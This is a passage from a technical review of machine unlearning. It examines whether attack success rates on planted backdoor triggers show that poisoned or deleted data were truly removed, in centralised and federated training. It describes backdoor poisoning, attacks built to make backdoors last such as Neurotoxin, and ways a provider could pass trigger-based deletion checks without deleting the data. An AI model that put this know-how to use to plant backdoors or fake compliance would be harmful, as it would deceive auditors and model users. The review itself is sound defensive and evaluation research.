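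Some of the rise in attack success rate is harmless, because a model that again uses the label "bird" will sometimes use it by mistake. The repaired ResNet-18 with a known trigger is 59.87% accurate, so if its errors were spread evenly, it would label about 4.5% of non-bird images as birds. Such errors would account for nearly half of its 9.79% attack success rate, but almost none of the 92.17%.

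Repair doesn't always involve this trade-off. On MNIST with a known trigger, it restored accuracy on the target class to 96.09% while ASR rose to only 0.41%. But on CINIC-10, a larger collection of small photographs, the repair step reduced the model's accuracy to 10%.

SEAM also ends with training on clean images, yet Zhu and colleagues found that the backdoor stayed suppressed. This is probably because SEAM's forgetting stage retrains the network on labels that contradict everything it had learned, which may weaken the trigger's effect more than multiplying the weights once. Hsieh and colleagues did not include SEAM in their comparison, so nobody has tested this explanation on the same models. In either case, the relevant ASR is the one measured after the last training step, because that is the model people will use.

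### When the operator has found only part of the poison

An operator who repairs a model on its own training data also risks using data that is still poisoned. In tests by Goel and colleagues, described in the first section, retraining failed even with 80% of the poison removed.

Their CIFAR-10 experiment had 500 poisoned images. Finding and removing 80% of them leaves 100 among the remaining 49,600 images. These 100 can still matter because, as with the patched 4s in the first section, only the patch predicts the planted label. All 100 therefore teach the model the same rule, and no clean image contains the patch to counteract it.

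Schoepf and colleagues point out that undiscovered random wrong labels spoil the model's answers only on the mislabelled images. But a few leftover triggered images are enough to restore the backdoor for every future image with the patch.

This does not show up in clean accuracy. Retraining raised clean accuracy by 0.75 points, from 90.52%, averaged over the different shares of poison found. Goel and colleagues report triggered accuracy rather than ASR, and a low value could in principle mean that the model gives triggered images a wrong label other than the planted one. But retraining brought no improvement over the backdoored model until the operator had found more than 80% of the poison, so the model is far more likely to be giving the planted label.

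Retraining without the 400 identified images is still exact unlearning of those images, so a comparison with the retrained model would show a gap of zero even though the backdoor still works. To measure the backdoor's remaining effect, the operator needs to compare the model's results on triggered images with its results on the same images without the trigger, as in the previous section.

Selective Synaptic Dampening, the one method that worked with only 10% of the poison identified, succeeded partly because it does no further training. It divides each weight's importance for the identified poison by its average importance for the whole training set, then shrinks the weights with high ratios. The undiscovered poison is too small a part of that set to change the average much. Goel and colleagues found a few weights with ratios as high as 800 in the poisoned model. When they swapped the labels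 of two classes instead, no ratio reached 200, which would explain why the method failed in that case.

The method took under two minutes, while retraining took 50, but it lowered clean accuracy by 8.94 points on CIFAR-10 and by 3.25 on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. For each result, the researchers chose the best of 50 combinations of settings, and performance depended heavily on the settings.

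The number of classes also matters. SCRUB failed on CIFAR-10 but worked well on medical images with only two labels, even when much of the poisoned data was unidentified. SCRUB pushes the model away from the planted label, and with two classes the only other label is the correct one.

### Later methods for partly known poison

Schoepf and Foster kept the idea of shrinking weights but traced the lost accuracy to weights that seem unimportant to the clean data only because their importance is poorly estimated. The estimate for these weights is close to zero, so dividing by it gives a huge ratio, and the method shrinks them by mistake. The earlier estimate used the squared length of the model's output, which exaggerates extreme values, so Schoepf and Foster replaced it with the plain length.

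The method also needed a rule for when to stop, since an operator who doesn't know how much poison there is can't tune it in the usual way. It shrinks weights more and more strongly until the model no longer gives the planted label to most of the identified poison, so ASR on those images is in effect the stopping rule. This guarantees a low rate on the same images, so the operator has to check the result on other triggered images.

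Their method correctly labelled 93.72% of unseen triggered images on average, compared with 83.41% for the original version and 40.68% for retraining. These averages cover cases ranging from one identified poisoned image to all of them. The retraining average therefore includes the cases where the operator had found all the poison and retraining worked, and it would be lower without them.

This method is specialised, however. Schoepf and colleagues tested it on triggers, swapped classes and random wrong labels. They corrupted 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and identified between 10% and 100% of them for unlearning. Averaged over all these cases, the method left the model with a clean accuracy of only 53.06%.

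Repairing the damaged model on the training data brings the trigger back, and their own method, REM, is designed to avoid this. REM first adds spare neurons to the network, then removes the corruption from the original part using only the identified corrupted examples. Next it repairs the model on all the training data, while sending the identified examples through one shared path in the spare neurons. The trigger rule is meant to form there, including whatever the undiscovered examples contribute. Finally, REM deletes the spare neurons to remove the rule.

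In one test that used a trigger, with half the poison identified, the share of poisoned images given the planted label fell from 99% to about 10% within five passes through the data. The researchers describe 10% as chance. If the rate is inclusive, 10% would mean that the backdoor is gone. Across all three kinds of corruption, REM gave 81.16% of corrupted images their true label, compared with 53.61% for retraining and 35.33% for the untouched model. Clean accuracy was about the same as after retraining.

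It is less clear that REM works because of the redirection. Without it, the share of corrected images fell by about four points, to 77.31%, but the figures with and without redirection each have a standard error of around two points. Both figures are averages over all three kinds of corruption, so redirection might matter more for triggers alone.

*Delta-Influence* (2024) searches for the rest of the poison. It starts from one or more inputs that the deployed model gets wrong and traces the errors back to the training data using influence functions, which estimate how much each training example contributed to a given answer. In the reported tests, retraining without the identified examples removed several kinds of poisoning and did better than five existing detection methods. If such a search finds nearly all the poison, retraining becomes a sound remedy again. But the search needs at least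 one known failure to start from, and an attacker who has not yet used the trigger will not have provided one.

### Easy triggers and well-informed operators

Most of these results come from visible patches on 32×32-pixel images, classified by networks that are small by current standards. However, Zhu and colleagues included language models, and Schoepf and Foster also tested on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Together, these results provide little evidence of how well the methods would work on a large language model with a trigger made of ordinary words.

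Some triggers are harder to unlearn, even on small images. Hsieh and colleagues tested Narcissus, a faint optimised pattern that the attacker adds only to images of the target class, so every label stays correct. When the trigger was known, activation-guided editing scored 46.51 on Narcissus and above 91 on each of seven other triggers. Goel and colleagues note that they did not test attackers who design the poison with the unlearning method in mind.

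They also assume that the identified images are a random sample of the poison, as they would be if the operator carefully inspected a random part of the dataset. An automatic detector is more likely to find conspicuous images. If an attacker used a bright patch and a faint one, the operator might find only images with the bright patch, remove that backdoor and measure an ASR near zero, even though the faint patch still worked.

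In all these studies the testers planted the trigger themselves, so they could measure ASR even for methods that received no information about it. An operator facing a real attack must recover the trigger before measuring ASR. Several of the methods also need the whole training set in one place. Selective Synaptic Dampening uses it to estimate which weights matter, and REM uses it to repair the model. In federated learning the server cannot access the whole training set.

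## Why does attack success rate behave differently in federated learning?

In federated learning, ASR can fall simply because the client that planted the backdoor has left and the others keep training. Most federated unlearning methods include several rounds of this training, so the unlearning step itself may contribute little to a low final ASR. However, how quickly backdoors fade varies greatly between experiments, and some remain after a long period of recovery training.

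### One client in ten

When ten clients hold equal amounts of data, each contributes a tenth of the averaged model. If only one has triggered images, nine tenths of each new model comes from clients whose data don't reinforce the backdoor.

That doesn't limit ASR to a tenth of its usual value, because each round starts from the model that the last one produced and the backdoor can build up. A simplified model shows how. Let $b_k$ be the number of points that the trigger adds to the target label's score after round $k$. Suppose the backdoored client's local training always restores this to full strength $s$, each of the other nine clients leaves a fraction $r$ of it, and the trigger's effect averages in the same way as the weights (only roughly true of a deep network). Then

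$$b_{k+1}=0.9\,r\,b_k+0.1\,s, \qquad b^{*}=\frac{0.1\,s}{1-0.9\,r},$$

where $b^{*}$ is the level at which it settles. If the other clients leave the backdoor alone ($r=1$), it climbs to full strength, and 20 rounds are enough to reach 88% of it. If they leave 70% of it each time, it settles at about 27%. An attacker can also multiply its own update by ten before sending it, which cancels the averaging unless the server limits the size of updates.

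One malicious client in ten is often enough to implant a backdoor. In *Causal Unlearning in Collaborative Optimization*, Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026) trained a CIFAR-10 model with ten clients, one of which was malicious and had a trigger on half of its images. After 20 rounds, ASR was 84.35%.

Once the malicious client leaves, the term $0.1\,s$ disappears and the formula becomes $b_{k+1}=r\,b_k$. Any erosion by the other clients now shrinks the backdoor toward zero, whereas before it only held the backdoor at a certain level.

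Clients also hold different data, which can change ASR for reasons unrelated to the trigger. In their survey *Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks*, Ng, Daluwatta and colleagues (2026) note that removing a client with rare data can affect the model disproportionately. Suppose the target label is "truck" and the departing client held most of the trucks. A model trained without that client will seldom predict "truck" for any image, so its ASR will be low even if the trigger still has some effect on the scores. Checking accuracy on clean images of the target class would reveal this.

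### Who can unlearn, and who can measure?

The server receives weights or updates but never images, so it can't look for triggered images, and it can't compute ASR unless somebody supplies the trigger. A researcher in a laboratory knows the trigger and can measure ASR from outside, but in a working federation the only participant who knows it may be the client that has just left. Ng and colleagues note that deletion requests from clients who have dropped out are hard to handle for much the same reason.

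Many methods get around the missing data by having the departing client do the unlearning. Karimian, Bagheri and colleagues (2026), in *f-fum*, call this active unlearning, and call methods passive if they work when the client is unavailable or unwilling. Active unlearning suits a hospital that wants its data removed. It makes much less sense as a defence against an attacker, who would have to run the procedure honestly on its own poisoned data and send back the result. Mahdavi and colleagues present their method as a quick first response to a backdoor attack, but their algorithm relies on the clients that hold the data to be forgotten to compute the correction, and in a backdoor attack that includes the malicious client. The server could avoid this only by obtaining the poisoned data some other way.

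Active methods usually damage the shared model because the departing client can't see what the other clients need. The remaining clients then repair the model in recovery rounds, which are ordinary rounds of federated training without the departed client.

### How the usual test took shape

*Federated Unlearning with Knowledge Distillation* (2022), by Wu, Zhu and Mitra, is an early example of the test. Like the 2024 method described in the first section, theirs subtracts the server's stored copies of the departing client's updates, then repairs the model by distillation from the old model's outputs on unlabelled images. The old model still has the backdoor, but these images don't contain the trigger, so distillation transfers only the model's ordinary behaviour. The researchers planted a backdoor through one client and checked whether it remained after unlearning.

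Halimi and colleagues took over the planted trigger but objected to the rest. Stored updates can leak private information, they argue, and a server may have no suitable unlabelled data. Their own method, gradient ascent by the departing client, needs neither. The client doesn't start the ascent from the shared model, however. It first computes the average of the other clients' latest models, which it can do alone because it knows its own contribution:

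$$w_{\text{ref}}=\frac{N w^{T}-w_i}{N-1}.$$

Here $w^{T}$ is the final shared model, $w_i$ is the departing client's last local model, and $N$ is the number of clients. This starting point is already the result of a round without the departing client.

Halimi and colleagues therefore measured ASR after three changes: the client's last model had been removed from the average, gradient ascent had run, and the remaining clients had trained for one more round. The comparison with retraining shows that the end result is good, but it doesn't separate the effects of the three changes. Measuring ASR on $w_{\text{ref}}$ would have helped a great deal. They did keep recovery short, measuring ASR after one round and clean accuracy after five in their main comparisons.

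Later work adopted this design, often with the same share of triggered images. Karimian and colleagues use the same two set-ups, with five and ten clients. Han, Zhu and colleagues (2024) applied the design to vertical federated learning in *Vertical Federated Unlearning via Backdoor Certification*. They treat a fall in the backdoor's success as a sign that unlearning worked, and add membership inference as another check. The one-in-ten arithmetic doesn't apply there, because the model combines the parties' features instead of averaging ten complete models. But their method also ends with a few rounds of further training, so the same doubt about what caused the fall remains.

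### What happens if nobody unlearns anything?

Wei and colleagues tested this directly by training two ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10, each with ten clients. The client due to leave had ordinary images in one version and a backdoor set in the other, with a trigger in the images and the labels changed to a chosen class. The remaining nine clients then continued training each model, without gradient ascent, pruning or any other unlearning step. Wei and colleagues tracked accuracy on test images and on the departed client's dataset, where accuracy in the backdoor version presumably means agreement with the planted labels.

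Accuracy on the backdoor set fell quickly, while accuracy on the ordinary set fell only slightly. The curves show this difference clearly, but they come without numerical values, so they don't give a rate of decline per round.

We can judge the slight fall in accuracy on the ordinary set against another of their experiments, which used the same dataset, network and number of clients. In that experiment, the original model classified 99.37% of the departing client's images correctly, and three models retrained without that client scored between 79.06% and 80.49%. Successful forgetting should therefore lower accuracy by about 19 or 20 points. Continued training lowered it far less, although it would have passed a backdoor test easily.

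The difference comes from how each dataset relates to the remaining data. The remaining clients have similar images with the same labels, so training on those keeps the model accurate on most of the departed client's images too. About a fifth of the departed images are harder, and the original model got most of these right only because it had trained on them. But continued training doesn't push the model away from the correct answers, so what it memorised about these images can stay for a long time.

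A patched cat labelled "truck", by contrast, conflicts indirectly with the remaining clients' data. Those clients have no patched images, but they have thousands of images of cats labelled "cat". Training on these raises the score for "cat" whenever the shape of a cat appears, even with a patch in the corner, so the patch has to raise the score for "truck" by more and more to change the prediction. Wei and colleagues describe the planted labels as conflicting with the remaining data, whereas ordinary images largely overlap with it. They conclude that a method's success on a backdoor set doesn't show that it can forget ordinary data, and propose comparing accuracy on groups of images sorted by how strongly the model memorised them.

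This differs from the centralised results, where fine-tuning on clean images often left the backdoor in place because the loss on those images was already small. The most likely reason is how far the weights move. In the experiments of Wei and colleagues, nine clients together train on 90% of the training images, and each fits the model to its own data before the server averages the results. A centralised operator may have only a few hundred clean images that the model already classifies correctly. Centralised fine-tuning can also lower ASR when it moves the weights a long way. Hsieh and colleagues found this with 5,000 images, although their model lost much of its accuracy.

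### The fine-tuning control

Suppose a backdoor has an ASR of 90% when its client leaves, and each round of ordinary training by the others multiplies the rate by 0.7. After eight rounds,

$$0.90\times 0.7^{8}\approx 0.052.$$

ASR is now about 5%, although no unlearning method has been applied. If researchers had applied one before those eight rounds and reported 5% at the end, the method would appear to have removed the backdoor even though it had contributed nothing.

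The result depends heavily on how much of the attack success rate remains after each round. The table repeats the calculation for two cases in which it fades more slowly. All the figures are hypothetical, and they exclude the small attack success rate that a clean model's errors produce.

| Share of ASR left by each round | After 4 rounds | After 8 rounds | After 20 rounds |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
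| 0.70 | 21.6% | 5.2% | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 59.0% | 38.7% | 10.9% |
| 0.98 | 83.0% | 76.6% | 60.1% |

In the previous section's example of the patched cat and the label "bird", the patch added 15 points and needed to add more than 6 to change the answer for a typical cat. If each round leaves 70% of the effect, those 15 points become 10.5, then 7.35, then about 5.1, so the attack on that image works for two rounds and fails in the third. Real backdoors won't fade by the same factor every round. Different images also need different amounts, so across a whole test set ASR may hardly move at first and then drop steeply. A tester who stops after the drop will report a much lower ASR than one who stops a round or two earlier.

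Testers need a fine-tuning control to separate the two causes. The remaining clients train the original backdoored model for the same number of rounds as the tested method, with the same data, learning rate and number of local passes, but without the unlearning step. Comparing the two models' ASR after each round then shows what the unlearning step added.

Looking only at ASR after the last round can lead readers to miss an unlearning step's real contribution, as well as to credit it with one it didn't make. Suppose a method's unlearning step cuts ASR from 90% to 30%, and eight recovery rounds then each multiply ASR by 0.7. The method ends at 1.7% and the control at 5.2%. Both results look like complete removal, but the gap before recovery was 60 points. It therefore helps to report ASR immediately after the unlearning step as well.

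The control is also imperfect, because a method that damages the model raises its loss on clean images, so the first recovery rounds change the weights more than they would in an undamaged model. The damage could therefore make the backdoor fade faster even if it isn't aimed at the forget set. One could test for this by randomly damaging a copy of the model until its clean accuracy is equally low, then giving it the same recovery.

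The retrained model shows what ASR should be at the end, and the control shows what it would have been without the unlearning method. The control matters when a paper credits its method with the fall in ASR. A company that only wants to be rid of a backdoor doesn't need to know which step removed it. For that company, a control that reaches the retrained model's rate is good news, because ordinary training is simple and doesn't need the attacker's help.

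### A low rate after constrained recovery

Li, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *FedCARE*, are concerned with the opposite problem, that recovery may undo the unlearning. Their method begins with a generator, a small network that the server trains to produce synthetic images of each class from the shared model alone. These images stand in for the data the server can't see. The departing client then runs gradient ascent on its own data, but corrects each step so that it doesn't damage performance on the synthetic images. If $g_u$ is the direction that raises the loss on the forget set and $g_{\text{ref}}$ the direction that raises it on the synthetic images, the client moves along

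$$d=g_u-\frac{\max(0,\langle g_u,g_{\text{ref}}\rangle)}{\lVert g_{\text{ref}}\rVert^{2}}\,g_{\text{ref}}.$$

When the two directions conflict in this sense, the formula removes the part of the step that would raise the loss on the synthetic images. Otherwise it leaves the step unchanged.

During recovery, the remaining clients freeze the feature-extraction layers and train only the final classifying layer. The server then subtracts from their averaged update any part that points back toward that layer's pre-unlearning weights.

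The test used CIFAR-10 and ten clients with very unevenly distributed classes. The times in the table cover unlearning and recovery together.

| Method | ASR | Clean accuracy | Time (seconds) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Retraining | 0% | 80.01% | 7,892 |
| FedCARE | 0% | 79.42% | 200 |
| FedOSD | 0% | 79.31% | 479 |
| FedSE | 8.71% | 62.72% | 1,381 |
| FedEraser | 12.56% | 78.33% | 1,429 |
| MoDe | 25.87% | 73.45% | 3,438 |
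| NoT | 38.64% | 77.66% | 4,023 |

FedOSD replaces gradient ascent with gradient descent on a modified loss and corrects for conflicting gradients. FedSE and FedEraser rely on stored information from training. MoDe distils knowledge from randomly degraded models. NoT flips the sign of some weights and then trains the model until it works again.

FedCARE matches the retrained model's ASR of 0% and comes within 0.6 points of its clean accuracy, in about a fortieth of the time retraining takes. An ASR of 0% is slightly odd, since a model that misclassifies a fifth of clean images would normally classify about 2% of triggered images as the target by accident. Uneven data might explain this, if the retrained model rarely mistakes other classes for the target.

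The two slowest approximate methods have the highest ASR. NoT took half as long as full retraining, and most of that time went to further training, but the trigger still worked in more than a third of cases. This suggests that the remaining clients' training does not always erase a backdoor quickly.

Li and colleagues also tested their method with parts removed. The final ASR was 45.77% when ordinary federated training replaced the restricted recovery, and 20.71% when layers were frozen but the server did no filtering. They interpret the higher rates as relearning. The remaining clients' data doesn't contain the trigger, so training on it can't create the backdoor from scratch, but it can move weights back toward their old values, and some of those weights may serve both the ordinary task and the backdoor. Repair restored the backdoor through the same mechanism in the centralised experiments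 of Hsieh and colleagues.

The numbers fit another explanation equally well: gradient ascent, limited by the correction for synthetic images, may never have removed the whole backdoor, and ordinary recovery may have failed to remove the rest. Measuring ASR just before recovery would distinguish the two explanations, but the comparison gives only the final rate. A rise from near zero to 45.77% would indicate relearning, while a fall from 70% would indicate slow fading. When Li and colleagues left out the correction but kept the restricted recovery, ASR was 0%, so gradient ascent without the correction was strong enough to remove this backdoor, though it lowered accuracy on the other classes by about four points.

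### A high rate with no recovery at all

HF-KCU, the method of Mahdavi and colleagues, has no recovery rounds, so any fall in ASR comes from the unlearning step itself. The method estimates the parameters that retraining would have produced, using the influence formula from the first section. To avoid inverting the matrix $H$, the client approximately solves $Hv=g$ with ten steps of the conjugate gradient method, where $g$ is the gradient of the loss on the forgotten data. Each step needs only the product of $H$ with a vector, not $H$ itself. The client then sends the server an update based on $v$, which the server applies once.

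| Model | ASR | Clean accuracy | Time (seconds) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before unlearning | 84.35% | 72.65% | none |
| HF-KCU | 71.37% | 72.61% | 4.34 |
| Retrained without the malicious client | 9.64% | 72.58% | 1,867.89 |

HF-KCU lowered ASR by 13 points, while retraining lowered it by almost 75. The retrained model's 9.64% is close to the 10% that a model without a backdoor would get if the test included images of the target class. If it did, HF-KCU's ASR on the other classes would still be around 70%. That is poor protection against anyone who knows the trigger, even as a first step before retraining.

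The update is probably too small to change clean accuracy much or to remove most of the backdoor. To keep the model stable, the client limits the length of its update to 1% of the length of the model's weight vector. The server then multiplies the update by the client's share of the data, about a tenth, and the other nine clients contribute an update of zero. With the paper's standard settings, the weights can therefore move by at most about 0.1% of their length.

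The printed formula also has a problem, because it subtracts the estimated correction where the formula in the first section adds it. To a first approximation, subtracting it would improve the model's performance on the forgotten data instead of weakening it. Since ASR did fall, the minus sign may be only a misprint.

The more usual checks did not reveal this weakness. In a separate test with an ordinary client, a membership inference attack was right 49.9% of the time after HF-KCU, compared with 50% for the retrained model and 85% before unlearning. Clean accuracy was nearly the same for all the models. The planted trigger revealed the weakness because there were no recovery rounds afterward that could have masked it.

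### Backdoors that outlast the attacker

Attackers want backdoors that last, and research on federated attacks treats durability as a goal. *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) uses the fact that honest clients mostly change some of the model's weights and leave others nearly unchanged. The attacker estimates from updates to the shared model which weights honest clients barely change, then confines the backdoor to those weights so that later rounds do little to overwrite it. Across ten language and image tasks, this roughly doubled how long backdoors lasted.

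In the simplified model from earlier, such an attack brings $r$ closer to 1. The table of fading rates shows the effect over eight rounds. If each round leaves 70% of ASR, the backdoor is nearly gone, but if each round leaves 98%, ASR falls only from 90% to 77%. The trigger in most unlearning tests is an ordinary patch that wasn't designed to last. Its disappearance during recovery is weak evidence that the same kind of training would remove a backdoor that an attacker has built to withstand it.

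Even plain patches don't fade at a predictable speed. NoT is close to the random-damage control described above, because its sign change isn't aimed at the forget set and the rest of the method is ordinary training. Two studies from 2026 tested NoT against planted triggers and got very different results.

| Study and placement of the poison | Dataset | ASR after NoT | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---:|---:|
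| Li and colleagues, one client of ten | CIFAR-10 | 38.64% | 77.66% |
| Karimian and colleagues, one client of ten | CIFAR-100 | 0.38% | 46.18% |
| Karimian and colleagues, one client of five | CIFAR-100 | 0.59% | 44.40% |
| Karimian and colleagues, 10% of the images of each of five clients | CIFAR-100 | 34.30% | 38.58% |

With one client in ten poisoned, the same method left more than a third of the attacks working or almost none, depending on the test. The tests differed in dataset, in how the classes were divided among clients and in the amount of training, and any of these could explain the difference in results. The ASR from one such test therefore can't be treated as a property of the method.

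Karimian and colleagues warn that a low ASR can come from a damaged model that rarely predicts the target label, and they point to NoT as a possible case. With five clients, NoT had a clean accuracy of 44.40% and an ASR of 0.59%, while one version of their own method had 50.10% and 5.80%. If a model with NoT's accuracy on 100 classes spread its errors evenly, it would assign about 0.56% of triggered images to the target label, which is very close to NoT's ASR. The same calculation for their own version gives 0.50%, less than a tenth of its ASR. So on these figures, NoT seems to have removed the backdoor but also lost accuracy, while the more accurate model kept some of it.

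All methods in that study had the same maximum number of communication rounds with the server, which makes the comparison fairer than most. However, the study didn't compare them with ordinary training for the same number of rounds. For each method, the researchers also chose the saved model with the highest clean accuracy on a validation set. This model will often come from late in recovery, when the backdoor has had the most time to fade.

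### Can the two settings be compared?

The contrast with centralised training comes from separate experiments. None of the studies discussed so far ran the same attack and unlearning method in both settings, and the usual tests differ in other ways besides whether a server averages the weights.

Federated and centralised tests can differ in how much clean data is available for repair. Centralised tests often assume an operator with between 50 and 5,000 clean images. In a federated test on CIFAR-10 with ten clients, recovery uses the nine remaining clients' entire datasets, about 45,000 images. Some of the apparent effect of averaging may therefore come from having far more clean data. A centralised operator who knew which images were poisoned and trained on all the rest might see the backdoor fade in the same way.

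The poisoned data is also distributed differently. Centralised tests mix it in with the rest of the training data, while the usual federated test gives all of it to one client. The other clients' training therefore works against the backdoor from the start, and all the poisoned data disappears at once when that client leaves.

The last two rows of the table come closest to isolating this factor. In one, a single client of five had triggers on 66% of its images, or about 13% of all training images. In the other, all five clients had triggers on 10% of their images. The total share of poisoned images was similar, but ASR after NoT was 0.59% with one poisoned client and 34.30% with five. This fits the idea that a backdoor is easier to erase when most clients never trained on images with triggers.

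However, concentrating the poison in one client doesn't make removal easier for every method. The method of Karimian and colleagues first trains the model to disagree with the original model on the forget set, then to agree with it on retained data. With the same measure of disagreement in both cases, it left an attack success rate of 5.80% when one client held the poison and 0.34% when all five did. This may be because all five clients took part in the forgetting step in the second case, but only one did in the first.

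A direct comparison would train the same network with the same poisoned images in three arrangements: pooled in one place, held by a single client, and spread evenly over all clients. Each model would then receive the same unlearning method and the same number of training steps on the same clean images, and each arrangement would have a fine-tuning control. If the backdoor faded at the same speed in all three controls, the averaging itself would matter little, and the amount of clean training would explain most of the difference.

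## Does a low rate on a planted trigger prove that data were forgotten?

A low rate is evidence of deletion but doesn't prove it, because a trigger can stop working while the model still carries the influence of the rest of the data it was supposed to forget. A trigger that still works is much stronger evidence that deletion failed. Writing the check as a statistical test shows both points most clearly.

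### A deletion request as a statistical test

In *Towards Probabilistic Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Sommer, Song and colleagues (2020) designed such a test, later called Athena, for users of an online service that trains one model on many people's data. A user who may later want to check a deletion picks a private trigger and a target label at random. For images, the trigger was four random pixels set to a fixed value. For news articles, it was four chosen words that replaced four of the last 15 words. The user adds the trigger to part of their data, changes the labels of that part to the target and uploads everything. After asking the company to delete the data, the user sends the model triggered inputs and counts how many get the target label.

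If the company deleted the data, the trigger should work with some low probability $q$. If the company kept them, it should work with a high probability $p$. In $n$ queries, the chance of exactly $k$ successes is

$$\binom{n}{k}r^k(1-r)^{n-k},$$

where $r$ is $q$ or $p$. The user sets a threshold in advance and concludes that the company kept the data if the count reaches it.

Suppose $p=0.8$ and $q=0.1$, and the user sends ten queries and treats five or more successes as a sign that the company kept the data. A company that deleted them would produce one success on average, and the chance of five or more is

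$$\sum_{k=5}^{10}\binom{10}{k}0.1^k\,0.9^{10-k}\approx 0.0016.$$

The user would therefore wrongly accuse an honest company in about 0.16% of cases. A company that kept the data would produce eight successes on average, and the chance that it would produce four or fewer and escape detection is about 0.64%. Lowering the threshold from five to four would cut the chance of missing such a company to 0.09% but raise the rate of false accusations to 1.28%, while making more queries can reduce both errors.

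Sommer and colleagues allow a 0.1% risk of falsely accusing a company and calculate the risk of wrongly clearing one that kept the data. The table gives their results for 30 queries, with 5% of users planting triggers in half of their data.

| Dataset | Classes | Success rate, data kept ($p$) | Success rate, data deleted ($q$) | Risk of wrongly clearing the company |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| EMNIST (handwritten digits) | 10 | 95.60% | 10.98% | $3.2\times10^{-22}$ |
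| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 95.67% | 7.75% | $4.1\times10^{-24}$ |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 93.87% | 0.08% | $2.0\times10^{-34}$ |
| AG News (news articles) | 4 | 95.64% | 26.49% | $6.6\times10^{-12}$ |

The values of $q$ are all close to one divided by the number of classes, which suggests that they are inclusive rates, counting inputs that already belong to the target class. Leaving those inputs out would make the test more accurate. If $q$ were 0.1% and $p$ still 80%, either error would occur in less than 0.005% of cases with ten queries and a threshold of two.

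On every dataset except ImageNet, the "deleted" users were people whose data the researchers had set aside before training. On ImageNet, the researchers tested new triggers that the model had never seen. The experiment therefore shows that the test can distinguish full retraining from no deletion. Approximate unlearning may fall between the two. If it left a trigger that worked 40% of the time, the model would fail the ten-query test in about 37% of cases.

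### What the calculation assumes

The formula gives an error risk of $10^{-24}$, but this figure does not describe any real audit. It assumes that the queries are independent, that each has the same chance of success, and that the user knows $p$ and $q$.

The user has to estimate both rates. Testing the trigger soon after training gives $p$, and testing it before uploading any data gives $q$. If the user can't query the model that early, they can estimate $q$ with a trigger that nobody has planted. A careful user would assume a somewhat lower $p$ and a higher $q$ than measured. Sommer and colleagues also advise making these estimates close to the deletion request, since a model that keeps training on new data may lose the trigger without any deletion. The company must not know which user is asking, or it could treat that user's queries differently.

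The assumption of a single success rate is the weakest. Some users' triggers had a high success rate even though the model had never trained on their data, probably because another user had picked a similar trigger and the same target label. Suppose this happens to 2% of the users whose data the company deleted, and their triggers work 80% of the time. The ten-query test's risk of a false accusation then rises from 0.16% to about 2.1%. Sending more queries would not prevent these false accusations, because the triggers do work on the model.

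Differences between users also make it easier to conclude wrongly that a company complied. On CIFAR-10, the average rates imply the tiny risk in the table, but when Sommer and colleagues accounted for these differences, they put the risk for a single user at 3.8%. It fell below one in 100,000 if three users pooled their results. But pooling only helps if the company treats all three alike. If it honours two requests and ignores the third, users may not be able to tell from the average.

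### Other reasons for a trigger to stop working

The test compares only two possibilities, but the company could also have kept the data and removed the trigger. The success rate would then be about $q$, so the company would pass the ten-query test 99.84% of the time, just as if it had deleted everything. More queries can't separate these two cases, because the expected count is the same in both.

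Backdoor defences are built to remove triggers in this way. Sommer and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse, which looks for the smallest change to an input that makes the model give each label. If one of these changes is suspiciously small, the defence treats it as a trigger, adds it to clean images with their correct labels and trains the model on them. This lowered $p$ from 95.60% to 66.61% on EMNIST, and to 75.90% on CIFAR-10. The test still worked. Even on EMNIST, where $p$ was lower, the calculated risk of wrongly clearing the company after 30 queries was about 0.005%.

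Stronger defences exist, such as SEAM from the section on centralised training. A company might run something like it as a routine safety measure and pass a deletion test by accident. Sommer and colleagues accept that a perfect defence would defeat their method, but reply that the user would notice because the trigger would already fail before the deletion request. This is a fair answer for a defence that runs during training, but not for one the company applies later.

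*Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (2024) shows that a provider can pass tests of this kind without fully deleting the data.

Even if the company is honest and uses no defence, the trigger tracks only the marked data. In the main Athena experiments, half of each participating user's data had no trigger. *SMS* (2025), which proposes a marker tied to a user's genuine samples, objects that a backdoor links the model only to the backdoored samples and so can verify only their removal. The experiment by Wei and colleagues in the previous section shows that ordinary training can erase a departed client's planted labels while hardly affecting accuracy on its ordinary images.

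In *VERIFI*, a study of how a participant can check unlearning in federated learning, Gao, Ma and colleagues (2022) looked for the same link with several markers. They tracked the shared model's performance on each marker and on the leaving participant's data, from a few rounds before retraining to a few rounds after. The two moved closely together for every marker except the backdoor. This is a more direct objection than the general worry about unmarked samples, because the server did retrain the model, and the trigger was still a poor guide to how much the model's performance on the ordinary data had changed.

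Part of the reason may be when the trigger was planted. In Gao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, the participant planted the trigger in round 110, after announcing that it would leave, and unlearning began in round 120. The model therefore learned the trigger from a few recent updates, while the participant's ordinary data could have influenced it since the start. Marking the data before training, as in Athena, avoids this mismatch.

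### Is it acceptable to plant a backdoor at all?

Gao and colleagues object to the backdoor marker mainly because it is a security risk. In federated learning, every participant receives the shared model, so one participant's private test puts a working backdoor into everybody's copy. If unlearning is weak, the backdoor remains after that participant leaves.

At the end of training, about 80 rounds after unlearning began, the trigger still worked on MNIST in 58.17% of cases when the server did nothing and in 56.17% to 59.33% after three methods that subtract the participant's past updates. On CIFAR-10, the rate was 30.4% with no unlearning and 30.2% to 30.4% with the same three methods. The runs without unlearning serve as a fine-tuning control, and the methods barely changed the rate compared with that ordinary training, so the trigger test was still useful for identifying three methods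 that didn't work.

The model also fails to learn the marker under some conditions. On four datasets of larger images, including faces and chest X-rays, the planted trigger never worked better than random guessing. Some servers also use aggregation rules that limit the effect of unusual updates, such as taking the median of the participants' values for each weight instead of the mean. On CIFAR-10, the trigger's success rate before unlearning was 84.8% with ordinary averaging but only 9.8% with the median. Such a rule removes the security risk, but it also makes the trigger useless as a test of unlearning. A participant who measured only after unlearning would see a rate of zero and might take it for successful deletion, although the model had hardly learned the trigger.

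Zhou, Fu and Dai (2024), in *TruVRF*, share the worry about security, especially for the other people whose data went into the model, and expect backdoor defences to weaken the test. They also object that a trigger can't show how much data the company deleted. They add that people can't mark data they have already released, so the test is useless for most existing models. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2026) likewise concludes that planted markers suit models whose developers planned for verification from the start.

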